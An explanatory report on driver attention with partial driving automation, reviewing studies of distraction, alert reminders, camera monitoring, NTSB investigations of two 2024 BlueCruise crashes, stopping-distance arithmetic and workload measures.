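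The researchers reviewed 18,928 occasions when Autopilot disengaged and found 8,729 "tricky situations," challenging ones in which the driver had to anticipate or respond. Several people judged each situation until they agreed, and they concluded that the driver had reacted in time in every case. According to *MIT Study*, a summary by Rei, a contributor to the technology forum Slashdot, drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of cases and responded quickly in 4.5%, with the rest classed as "other." The drivers covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot.

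This study covers far more driving than the Volvo study and measures something closer to safety. A driver who holds a phone but reacts to every hazard in time is in less danger than one would infer from the distraction figures.

Still, a perfect record in 8,729 tricky situations does not rule out a worrying number of misses. When an event has not occurred in a number of independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of trials, at the 95% confidence level. Here that is one miss in about 2,900 situations, or one every 37,500 miles on Autopilot. At 12,500 miles a year, a driver with that rate would go three years between misses. She would feel like an excellent supervisor but could still be in serious danger if a fair share of her misses ended in a crash.

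A bigger problem is that the researchers chose situations from occasions when Autopilot disengaged. A driver who doesn't notice a hazard usually won't disengage it, so if the hazard passes harmlessly, as most do, it never enters the sample. The study shows that drivers who took over tended to do so in time, but not how often drivers should have taken over and didn't.

Edward Niedermeyer raised other objections in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*. MIT recruited owners partly through online forums popular with Tesla enthusiasts, who might drive carefully to make Autopilot look good. MIT also screened and trained the people who borrowed cars. None of the drivers crashed, so the data contain no example of the failure that matters most. Niedermeyer acknowledges that Fridman and his colleagues disclosed several limitations, including the lack of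 teenage drivers.

Fridman and his colleagues suggested that the drivers stayed vigilant because Autopilot made enough mistakes, and its owners had experimented with it enough, for them to know where it fails. If that is right, vigilance could decline as the systems improve, so a result from Autopilot's early years may not hold for today's systems.

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) used newer data from 364 drivers and 99 car models to examine 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged, evidently having spotted a reason to intervene. But this sample also includes only takeovers, so it misses the hazards that nobody noticed. Some of the drives came from users of openpilot,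 an add-on driver assistance system that appeals to enthusiasts.

Partial automation could improve attention by freeing drivers to look further ahead. In two driving simulator experiments, people with no secondary task spent more of their time looking at clues to upcoming events when automation was doing the driving. That advantage disappeared when people had a secondary task they could do at their own pace. This suggests that automation gives drivers spare attention, and that how they use it depends on what else is within reach, which in a real car nearly always includes a phone.

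### Saving distractions for easy stretches

A driver who uses her phone more with the system on may be saving her messages for the stretches when it seems safest to read them, rather than using her phone more in total. Reagan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that drivers tend to start such tasks when they see no threat.

Suppose a driver would use her phone for six minutes of an hour's drive without partial automation. With the system on for the easier half of the trip, she uses it for five minutes in that half and one minute in the other. A camera would record five times as much phone use with the system on as with it off. But her total is unchanged, and most of it now happens on easier roads with the car holding its lane, so the system has probably made her phone use safer.

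Nearly all the road studies compare driving with the system on and off, so they can't show whether drivers do more distracting things overall or just save them for when the system is on. Finding out would require filming the same people for several weeks before they had the system and then for several months with it. The Volvo trials have no such earlier footage because drivers had Pilot Assist from the first day.

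The Volvo data give only limited evidence on whether drivers moved distracting tasks into periods with Pilot Assist or took on more of them. Across all driving modes, group B was distracted about 12% of the time in the first half of the month and 11% in the second, even though its distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled. But the group used Pilot Assist too little to have moved many tasks into it. Group C used Pilot Assist far more and was distracted for 23% of its driving overall, against 13% for group A and 12% for group B. Pilot Assist may have added to group C's distraction, but the group was also somewhat more distracted than the others when driving manually, so its members may just have been more distractible.

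Waiting for an easy moment to pick up the phone protects a driver only if the driving stays easy while she uses it, which she can't know in advance. In group C, distractions lasted 18 to 19 seconds on average with Pilot Assist on, compared with 10 to 13 seconds in manual driving. At 70 mph, a car travels about a third of a mile in 18 seconds, though the driver would probably look up several times in that distance.

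### What owners believe

If over-confidence explains why drivers look away, drivers who expect too much of their system should look away more. Surveys show that false beliefs are common but provide little evidence that these beliefs cause inattention.

In a University of Waterloo thesis, Dikmen surveyed early users of Tesla's systems. Failures were common, yet owners felt comfortable handling them and trusted the systems highly. They may have trusted themselves to catch the mistakes, and a better owner's manual would not fix that kind of over-confidence, which differs from believing the systems make no mistakes.

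Regular users of partial automation also tend to think that secondary tasks are safer with the system on, according to an earlier IIHS survey cited in *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024). They may be right. Reagan and colleagues agree that, all else being equal, a distracted driver should be safer with lane centering and adaptive cruise control, though nobody has demonstrated this. But drivers would be wrong to think that the system makes distraction safe, or to take on so many more distractions that they lose any advantage.

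An online survey comes closest to comparing belief with behavior. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes the survey, which covered 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation from Ford, General Motors, Nissan or Tesla. The Ford and Nissan systems allow shared steering, so a driver can move the car to one side of the lane while the system keeps helping. The GM and Tesla systems stop centering the car when the driver steers. Tesla drivers must then turn the system back on, while the GM system can resume by itself once the car is back in the center.

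Most owners believed that their system kept helping when they steered, whether or not it did. Many GM and Tesla owners were wrong, because their systems stop helping whenever the driver steers to adjust the car's position in the lane.

The owners then watched videos from the driver's point of view and said what they would do. In one, their car passed a pickup towing a trailer very close to the lane line. In another, the pickup and trailer had been weaving in and out of the lane. Owners with shared steering were 40% less likely than the others to say they would drive hands-free when passing the steady pickup, and 48% less likely when passing the weaving one. They were also 26% and 29% more likely, respectively, to say they would steer to one side. On a clear, empty road, the two groups gave similar answers about whether they would drive hands-free.

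Owners with much the same beliefs about their systems gave different answers, and the differences matched how the systems actually work. Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, concluded that shared steering may influence drivers "regardless of how they think their system is designed." She suggests that people are reluctant to steer if it means repeatedly turning the system back on.

This result calls for caution because owners were describing what they would do, and people may imagine themselves as more responsible than they are. People who buy Fords and Nissans may also differ from people who buy Teslas and Cadillacs. Hands-free driving does not explain the result, because each group included one hands-free system and one that requires hands on the wheel. A mistaken belief about steering is also fairly harmless, and wrongly believing that the car will brake for a stalled truck might have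 a much stronger effect on where people look.

The Volvo study hints that drivers' beliefs about the system do matter, although it was not designed to test this. Before their month began, groups A and B heard a presentation that emphasized the limitations of Pilot Assist. Group C heard one that emphasized its benefits, and a researcher demonstrated the system before they tried it. In the first two weeks, group C was distracted for 32% of its time with Pilot Assist on, against 6% for group A and 7% for group B. Over-confidence could explain this difference, but so could group C's newer software or its greater experience of highway driving, which was a condition of recruitment. A trial that assigned the two presentations at random would be cheap and would show whether they caused the difference. Reagan and colleagues also surveyed drivers' attitudes to technology at the start and end of the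 month, but did not test whether those attitudes predicted distraction.

In remarks quoted by The Drive, Elon Musk said that serious accidents almost always involve an experienced user, and he blamed complacency more than a lack of understanding. But experienced users drive most of the miles, so they would have most of the accidents even if experience made no difference.

### What reminders change

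Carmakers can more easily change what happens when drivers stop paying attention than what drivers believe. Mueller and colleagues studied how 14 first-time users of partial automation responded to Autopilot's reminders over a month in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 alerts.

At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only by detecting whether the driver was turning the steering wheel slightly. If it detected no movement, it showed a message and a flashing light on the central screen. If the driver still did not respond, the system sounded alerts, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

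| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%. By the end, drivers were getting a reminder about every three miles. They had learned how long they could ignore it before it escalated, and they almost always responded in time. They also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended.

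The 26% rise in reminders probably understates how much more often drivers let go of the wheel, because many of the early reminders were false alarms. In the first week, drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of reminders but were not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. By the fourth week, this had fallen to 43%. If the same shares apply to the reminders that nobody could code, reminders that caught a driver with both hands off the wheel rose from about 52 to 189 per 1,000 miles. The others fell from about 210 to 142 as drivers learned to turn the wheel enough when they were holding it.

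Drivers responded to the reminders mainly by putting a hand back on the wheel, as the sensor required. They had both hands off the wheel for 48% of the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder and 35% of the ten seconds after it. But the time they spent on activities unrelated to driving barely changed, from 26% to 23%. Although the reminders were meant to restore attention, they briefly drew drivers' eyes away from the road, because the message was on the central screen. Drivers looked at the road for 77% of the time before a reminder, 56% during it and 74% afterward. A typical reminder lasted three seconds, so drivers spent only about two-thirds of a second less looking at the road each time.

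Over the month, drivers also became less attentive in the seconds around the reminders. From the first week to the fourth, glances away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 percentage points, and so did time on activities unrelated to driving. Mueller and colleagues coded behavior only around alerts, so their data don't show how attention changed over whole trips. They also had no manual driving for comparison.

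Four of the 14 drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12. That driver tried to turn Autopilot back on after three of those lockouts, once within two seconds. Lockouts became rarer each week, and Mueller and colleagues see them as an effective deterrent for people who repeatedly stop paying attention. They may be right, but the decline mostly reflects one driver's behavior over the month. The drivers who were locked out were not always flouting the rules. In eight of the nine lockouts with clear enough video, their hands were on the wheel when the first reminder appeared, and some may not have noticed it.

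Because every car gave reminders, the study can't show how the same people would have behaved without them. The reminders may well have prevented some long lapses. But David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, says in its summary that if people learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, "that's exactly what they'll do." Bainbridge similarly worried that operators would fill in a log without noticing the numbers. Some Tesla owners even defeat the sensors deliberately, according to interviews cited by Reagan and colleagues.

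### Watching the eyes

A camera aimed at the driver's face should make it harder for an inattentive driver to avoid an alarm than a steering-wheel sensor does, because she can nudge the wheel while reading a message but has to at least look up for the camera. A camera should also avoid many of the false alarms that Tesla drivers got with their hands on the wheel, and people take an alarm more seriously when it is usually right.

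Drivers can also learn what triggers a camera-based alert. In the 2022 Fords, a very brief glance at the road reset the alert timer, so a driver could learn to look up just often and long enough to avoid a warning. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the driver takes in during each glance. A quick look might reveal brake lights ahead but not a car drifting slowly toward the driver's lane.

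The month-long evidence on reminders comes from cars that used a steering sensor, so it is a weak guide to how people adapt to cameras. The Model 3s in the study had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it. In 2024, Mueller and colleagues noted that NHTSA was leading a multiyear effort to collect data on how well commercial safeguards work on real roads.

The MIT coders could not judge from camera footage where drivers were looking in about a third of first-stage alerts, often because of darkness or sunglasses. Camera systems built to track gaze may do better, but they still track only the eyes and head, so a driver who is staring at the road and thinking about work looks much like one who is paying attention.

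Mueller and colleagues suggest adapting the reminders to each driver. A car could warn sooner and escalate faster if the driver has already ignored several alerts on the same trip, and leave more careful drivers alone. They have not tested this. Tesla regularly updates its cars' software over the air, so it could assign stricter reminders to some cars at random and compare how drivers behave over whole trips, including the parts they drive by hand.

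## How inattention becomes a crash

A driver who reads a message while partial automation is on usually does not crash. Her inattention causes a crash only if the system does not handle a hazard, no warning sounds, and she understands the danger too late to avoid it. She may be late because she is looking elsewhere, or because she is watching the road without expecting to act.

The hazard may be something the system is known not to handle, such as an object in the lane, or it may come from a malfunction. Researchers call a malfunction that triggers no alert a silent failure. A driver can't easily tell a silent failure from a known limitation, because the car keeps driving in both cases.

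### Time and distance

At 74.7 mph, the speed of one of the Fords in the NTSB report, a car covers about 110 feet (33 meters) a second. If the driver glances at a screen for two seconds, the longest glance that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens recommend, the car travels 219 feet (67 meters) before the driver begins to react.

Drivers also seem to react more slowly after a long glance away from the road. The NTSB cites a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens in which people drove manually and a hazard developed just after they looked back at the road, leaving about 2.5 seconds before impact. Drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never collided after glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, but took 2 seconds and collided more often after glances longer than 1.6 seconds.

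For braking, assume that the car slows at 1 g, or about 22 mph every second, after the brakes take 0.2 seconds to build up. The NTSB considers this typical of hard braking in a car like the Mach-E on a dry, level road. Then:

distance needed to stop = speed × (glance + reaction + 0.2 seconds) + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

| Speed | Eyes on the road, 1.5-second reaction | Two-second glance, then 2-second reaction |
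|---|---|---|
| 45 mph | 180 feet | 345 feet |
| 72 mph | 353 feet | 617 feet |
| 74.7 mph | 373 feet | 647 feet |

Small delays in braking matter a great deal because a car loses most of its speed near the end of its stopping distance. An attentive driver travelling at 74.7 mph can just stop in time for an obstacle 373 feet away. If she starts braking one second later, she hits it at about 57 mph.

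The table overstates the distance some drivers need, since at highway speeds steering around an obstacle often takes less room than stopping. But a driver also has to realize that the vehicle ahead is stationary, which is hard at night. Her main clue is looming, the growth of the vehicle's image in her eye. At a steady speed, the image grows nine times as fast at 400 feet as it does at 1,200 feet. A stopped car can therefore be in plain view for several seconds before it looks much different from a moving one.

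### Drivers who hit what they were looking at

Looking at the road is not always enough to prevent a crash. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments at a Swedish test track, and *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the drivers' reactions in more detail. In two of the experiments, 76 people supervised a Volvo for 30 minutes as it followed another car at up to 43 mph. A safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation. The researchers told participants to intervene whenever necessary and reminded anyone who looked away too much to watch the road.

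Then the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable car about 200 feet ahead. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds could have stopped about 25 feet short of it, yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. None of those 21 braked, about half never steered, and a third never put a hand on the wheel.

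The object came into view about 11 seconds ahead, then the lead car hid it again. The typical participant was visibly surprised more than seven seconds before reaching it. Drivers who crashed tended to show surprise later than the others, but many of them apparently saw the object and waited.

The researchers think these drivers expected the car to deal with the obstacle, and almost all of those who crashed said so afterward. All 21 also reported high trust that the automation would handle the situation, while none of the 26 drivers who reported low trust crashed. But participants rated their trust after the event, when someone who had just driven into an obstacle without braking had an obvious reason to say she was relying on the car.

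Better evidence comes from an experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, which Pipkorn and colleagues cite. When the vehicle ahead braked and adaptive cruise control failed without warning, drivers using it braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, which never slows for traffic. Drivers used to adaptive cruise control see the vehicle ahead loom larger each time just before their own car slows, so the start of a failure looks normal to them.

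Earlier inattention probably contributed too. About 70% of the Volvo drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the previous half hour. A driver who looks up needs time to work out what the traffic is doing and whether her car has detected it. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* argues that a sudden failure may not leave enough time for this. If so, a camera may confirm that a driver's eyes were on the road just before a crash even though she looked up too late to avoid it.

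Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not noticeably reduce crashes. Nine of the 30 drivers with that requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that holding the wheel might help more when a car suddenly steers the wrong way.

The experiment shows that a driver who has been given instructions and reminders, and is watching the road, can still fail to act. The test track may have made drivers less careful than usual, because there was no other traffic and the obstacles were soft. All 76 drivers used automation, so the results can't show how many would have hit the object when driving by hand.

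### When the car steers toward danger

Partial automation can also create a hazard by steering badly. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes test drives on a winding country road in cars with Volkswagen's and Tesla's systems, and a simulator scenario, programmed from recordings of those drives, in which the car drifts into the oncoming lane on a bend.

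George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested a failure of this type on 24 people in a virtual-reality simulator. The participants overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 31 mph and could steer but not brake. In every automated run, the car steered into the path of a motorcycle unless the driver intervened.

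The researchers compared two ways of dividing the steering between the driver and the system. With shared control, both could turn the wheel at any time. With traded control, the system steered alone until the driver pushed on the wheel hard enough to take over. Drivers reacted faster with shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations, a very large difference.

That figure probably exaggerates the benefit. George and colleagues counted drivers as having reacted once their steering opposed the system's under shared control, but once they gained authority over the steering under traded control. A fairer comparison is how close, in seconds, the car came to hitting the motorcycle, which they measured the same way in both conditions. Shared control was still better on this measure, but only by 0.35 standard deviations.

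Even so, the result suggests that steering may keep drivers more ready to act than resting their hands on the wheel. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* offers a possible reason. When people steer, their eyes guide their hands, and automatic steering breaks that connection. The paper cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers looked further ahead when the car steered itself, but their driving was less stable and they came closer to a collision after taking over.

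Drivers' sense of control was a poor guide to their performance in the motorcycle study, where slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of having sufficient control. The participants also had good reason to be alert, because the researchers had warned them that the system might cause collisions and it then failed in all eight automated runs. A driver who has had months without trouble would probably react more slowly.

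### San Antonio, February 2024

The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes in which the whole sequence from inattention to collision occurred on real roads. In one, at 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was traveling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, where the limit was 70 mph. Its driver was using BlueCruise hands-free and following directions to a charging station. The Ford struck a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the center lane, and the Honda's driver died.

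Nobody knows why the Honda had stopped. Its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver is impaired. The road was lit and straight enough for the Honda to be visible from about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds, away. A woman driving ahead of the Ford, in a car without cruise control, changed lanes in time but said she had narrowly avoided a collision. So an attentive driver could avoid the Honda, though not easily.

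BlueCruise alerted the Ford driver twice for looking away, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. The car recorded where he looked during the last five seconds. The distances below assume a constant 74.7 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Distance from the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Center screen | 548 feet |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 394 feet |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Center screen | 351 feet |
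| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 175 feet |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Center screen | 131 feet |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 22 feet |

An attentive driver would have needed about 373 feet to stop, and the Ford driver came within that distance of the Honda during his first brief look at the road. If he had recognized the Honda then, he could still have slowed down or steered. By the time he looked up again, he had 1.6 seconds left, which is about as long as an attentive driver takes to react.

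None of the driver's glances at the screen lasted two seconds, and each look at the road reset BlueCruise's five-second timer. The car therefore gave no alert in the last five seconds before the crash and recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. According to Ford's notes of a later conversation, he said that "he was definitely paying attention to the road."

The driver had looked away for at least five and possibly eight seconds before each of the two earlier alerts. The NTSB added the final four seconds and calculated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The period should be slightly longer than 30 seconds, because the first alert came 29 seconds before the crash and he must have looked away at least five seconds before that. Over this longer period, he was still looking away for roughly half the time.

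The NTSB found no evidence that the driver was tired. An image from two seconds before impact seems to show one eye closed and the other partly open, but a single frame isn't enough to tell drowsiness from a blink.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because he was distracted, likely by the navigation display, and it attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. The car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the road also contributed. The investigators believed that the driver understood the system and its limitations, which would suggest complacency more than over-confidence. But the owner's manual did not explain that adaptive cruise control ignores stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph, so he may not have known about the limitation most relevant to this crash.

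### Philadelphia, March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode was traveling at about 72 mph through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of both stopped cars died.

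For the last five seconds before the crash, the monitoring system classed the Ford driver, a 23-year-old woman, as looking through the windshield. But an image from two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When NTSB investigators put a test driver in the same position, the system classed looking at the phone as looking at the road.

The driver had also been drinking. The NTSB used a hospital test taken three and a half hours after the crash to estimate that her blood alcohol had been 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter when she crashed, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. Another test detected cannabis, but the available reports do not include when the sample was taken, so it is unclear whether cannabis affected her driving.

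Speed made the crash harder to avoid. Given the road's curve and slope, a driver could see the Elantra from at least 524 feet away, which is about 5 seconds of travel at 71 mph and 7.9 seconds at 45 mph. Under the assumptions used earlier, a driver at 72 mph who glanced away for two seconds just as the Elantra came into view would need 617 feet to stop and would hit it. After the same glance at 45 mph, the driver could stop with about 180 feet to spare.

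Her actual view of the Elantra may have been shorter, because a car ahead of her might have hidden it until late. That car swerved around the stopped vehicles, then lost control and hit the barriers. The NTSB could not tell whether it had blocked her view, because the Ford saved only two seconds of data on the traffic ahead.

The Ford's sensors detected the Elantra as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact. The detection had a confidence level of 0, and automatic emergency braking required level 5. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for the driver to react.

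The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's alcohol impairment, perhaps worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, likely by the phone, caused by her overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. It found that her speed and Ford's failure to integrate speed control properly with BlueCruise contributed to the crash. Ford offers a version of adaptive cruise control that follows speed limits, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it or set it to allow 20 mph over the limit.

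### Ford's explanation and possible remedies

Ford defended its decision to limit high-speed braking for stationary vehicles, telling the NTSB that its approach to false detections is "consistent with the industry." Ford's manual states that drivers are responsible for keeping their eyes on the road at all times.

The NTSB agreed with Ford that stopping for a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night was probably beyond the cars' collision avoidance systems. It also credited Ford with restricting hands-free driving to suitable roads and with using a camera as well as a steering sensor. But a car that can't reliably detect a stopped vehicle depends more on the driver's attention, which is a reason to monitor that attention more strictly than Ford did.

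Stricter monitoring already exists. Euro NCAP, a European program that rates cars for safety, expects a top-rated car to alert a driver who looks away for more than three seconds at a time or for a total of ten seconds out of thirty. The driver must look at the road for two seconds to reset the count, ten times as long as in the Fords. The San Antonio driver's glances in the last five seconds would not have reset it.

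The NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars warn drivers who repeatedly glance away from the road, even briefly, and detect when a driver is looking at a phone in the line of sight rather than the road behind it. It also asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to limit speeding more tightly. Emergency braking was already on in both crashes, so that change alone would not have prevented them.

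Better emergency braking might have helped. A federal standard due to apply to most new cars from September 2029 will require them to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, and at least to start braking at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph that began braking 146 feet from an obstacle would hit it at about 39 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, that reduction in speed would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision from about 76% to less than 1%.

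### Crashes with Tesla's Autopilot

NHTSA reviewed 956 reported crashes in an investigation of Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard. NHTSA found 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten.

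At 70 mph, a driver ten seconds from a hazard can look away for two seconds, take two more to react, and still stop with more than 400 feet to spare. A single ordinary glance is therefore unlikely to explain those 19 crashes. The drivers must have looked away for longer or repeatedly, or looked at the hazard without recognizing that they had to act.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and updated their software with alerts and other measures to keep drivers attentive. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing.

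Cars from other companies have crashed in similar ways. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* describes a December 2022 crash in which a car using a Level 2 system hit an engineering vehicle at a roadworks site at night. The road was straight and well lit, and the car gave no warning.

### Would the driver have crashed anyway?

These investigations prove that inattention during partial automation can kill people, but they can't establish whether partial automation causes more crashes than it prevents. Investigators examine crashes, not the far more numerous trips on which the car braked in time or kept a distracted driver in her lane. Federal crash reports are also incomplete.

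It is also hard to know what a driver would have done without the system. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, speeding and probably using her phone. People do these things in ordinary cars too, and 12,429 people died in American crashes involving a drunk driver in 2023. Without BlueCruise, she might have put the phone down to steer, or she might have run off the road sooner.

The case against automation is stronger in the San Antonio crash. The driver was sober, and he looked at a screen for four of the last five seconds before the crash, at nearly 75 mph. It is much harder to look away for that long while steering by hand, though some drivers do.

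Even if automation clearly made the driver less attentive in every crash investigators studied, the total number of crashes could still fall. Suppose a driver without the system meets 1,000 hazards over some distance and fails to respond in time to one of them, which causes a crash. Partial automation then handles 700 of those hazards, leaving 300 for the driver. If she misses 1 in 200 of those, there will be 1.5 crashes on average. If she misses 1 in 500, there will be 0.6, although she is twice as likely as before to miss any hazard left to her. In both cases, crash investigators would find that the car did not respond and the driver was not ready to.

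## Whether automation relieves effort and stress

Partial automation could make up for some lost attention by making driving less tiring. Many owners are convinced that it saves them effort, but researchers have had trouble measuring this.

### What owners report

Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, interviewed 103 Tesla drivers, who had used Autopilot for 27 months on average. In answer to open questions, 73 said Autopilot made driving less work, the most common theme, and 33 said it made driving less stressful. A computer programmer who thought hard all day wanted "a lot less brain work" on the highway. Another driver found stop-and-go traffic very stressful in an old car but was never startled on the highway with Autopilot on.

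Fifteen drivers said they had become less aggressive. One, who had several speeding tickets and reckless driving charges, no longer cared about speeding or other drivers' aggression. Such a change could prevent crashes even if the driver was no less tired.

The researchers did not ask each driver directly whether Autopilot reduced stress, so some who didn't mention a reduction may still have felt one. But they recruited the drivers, 91% of whom were men, through online Tesla communities. People who find the system tiring probably stop using it and are unlikely to join a forum about it.

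In the same interviews, 25 drivers reported more work with an early test version of Full Self-Driving, and 19 reported more stress. One had taken over 43 times on an 11-mile round trip. The interviews took place in 2022, so they are a poor guide to how tiring the current version is. But they suggest that drivers feel relief only when they don't expect to intervene every few minutes.

Nordhoff and colleagues cite research by Scott Hardman of the University of California, Davis, in which Autopilot users felt less mentally and physically strained during and after a trip. The relief afterward may matter more for safety, since people often drive the last part of a trip themselves.

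Drivers new to partial automation are less enthusiastic. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) lent cars with partial automation to 30 people in Utah who had never used it, and who then commuted in the cars for six to eight weeks. The 20 participants who completed every survey rated their agreement that automation reduces the stress of driving. Their average rose from 2.85 out of 5 at the start, just below neutral, to 3.5 by the end.

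### How researchers measure effort

Workload is how demanding a task is for the person doing it. Arousal is how activated the body is, from drowsy to alarmed. The two don't always match, since a nervous passenger has little to do but may be highly aroused. Researchers use several measures, and each can change for reasons unrelated to mental effort.

| Measure | What researchers record | Sign of higher demand or arousal | What else can affect it |
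|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX questionnaire | Ratings of demand, effort, performance and frustration after a drive | Higher score, from 0 to 100 | Less physical work, or annoyance with the system |
| Heart rate | Beats per minute | Faster | Moving the arms and legs |
| Heart rate variability | Changes in the time between beats | Less variation | Caffeine, medication, relaxation |
| EEG | Electrical activity at the scalp | Stronger theta waves at the front, weaker alpha waves toward the back | Blinks and eye movements |
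| Detection response task | How fast a driver presses a button when she feels a vibration | Slower or missed responses | Drowsiness |

The NASA-TLX mixes several kinds of demand. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) found in a simulator experiment that imperfect automation could frustrate drivers even while it reduced the mental and physical demands on them.

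Heart rate has a similar problem. In *Stress Evaluation in Simulated Autonomous and Manual Driving*, researchers recorded higher heart rates in manual driving but attributed part of the difference to the physical activity of driving. A common measure of heart rate variability is the root mean square of successive differences, or RMSSD:

RMSSD = √(average of the squared differences between successive beat intervals)

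If four successive intervals last 800, 840, 810 and 850 milliseconds, the differences are 40, −30 and 40, and RMSSD is about 37 milliseconds. RMSSD tends to fall when a driver is working harder mentally.

In EEG, theta waves (4 to 8 cycles per second) indicate mental effort, and alpha waves (8 to 12) weaken as a person engages with what she sees. The detection response task measures spare capacity by having the driver respond to a vibration that comes every three to five seconds. She takes longer to respond when she is busy with something else, but the task can't show what that is.

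### Questionnaires from the simulator

The strongest evidence of relief, apart from owners' accounts, is *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, a review of experiments by de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014). Across 32 studies that used questionnaires, average workload was 43.5 out of 100 in manual driving, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control, and 22.7 when the car controlled both steering and speed. All 15 studies that compared this last condition with manual driving found that workload was lower when the car was in control.

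The studies behind this average differ widely, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. Six of the 15 comparisons come from simulator experiments by Young and Stanton, the psychologists who proposed that attention shrinks to fit an easier task. Automation lowered workload by an average of 46 points in those six comparisons and about 10 points in the other nine.

The review mainly covered systems that let drivers stop watching the road and warn them when to take over, so some participants had less supervising to do than a driver using Autopilot. Only one of the 15 comparisons took place in real vehicles, in a military convoy, where workload fell from 51 to 40. The experiments lasted an hour on average, including training.

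In twelve studies, drivers completed 2.6 times as many assigned tasks on an in-car screen when steering and speed were automated as when they drove manually. This is good evidence that automation frees up time and attention, but also a warning that drivers might use them for things other than driving.

Heart rate tended to be lower with automation, but de Winter and colleagues considered this evidence weak. In a simulator study by Carsten and colleagues, for example, average heart rate was 82.3 beats per minute in manual driving and 75.6 with full control of steering and speed. Everyone drove manually first and with automation last, and heart rate tends to fall as people get used to an experiment.

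### Measurements on Utah highways

*No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands* (Lohani, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test on real roads, run by researchers at the University of Utah. The 71 drivers were aged 21 to 64, and none had used partial automation before. They drove a Cadillac CT6, a Nissan Rogue, a Tesla Model 3 and a Volvo XC90, though not everyone drove all four. In each car, they drove on two highways, manually and with automation, for about 20 minutes at a time. The researchers varied the order, and a research assistant sat in the passenger seat.

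Heart rate, RMSSD and reaction times on the detection task did not differ significantly between manual and automated driving. The researchers calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two statistical models predict the data. The data were at least 2,500 times as probable under a model that ignored automation as under one that included it. The researchers called this "extreme evidence" of no difference.

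That phrase is too strong. The model that included automation also let its effect vary by car and age group, and a Bayes factor penalizes complexity that the data don't support. The evidence is therefore strong against that model but weaker against a small average effect. Drivers reacted more slowly with automation on in seven of the eight combinations of car and age group. The average difference across all eight was 14 milliseconds.

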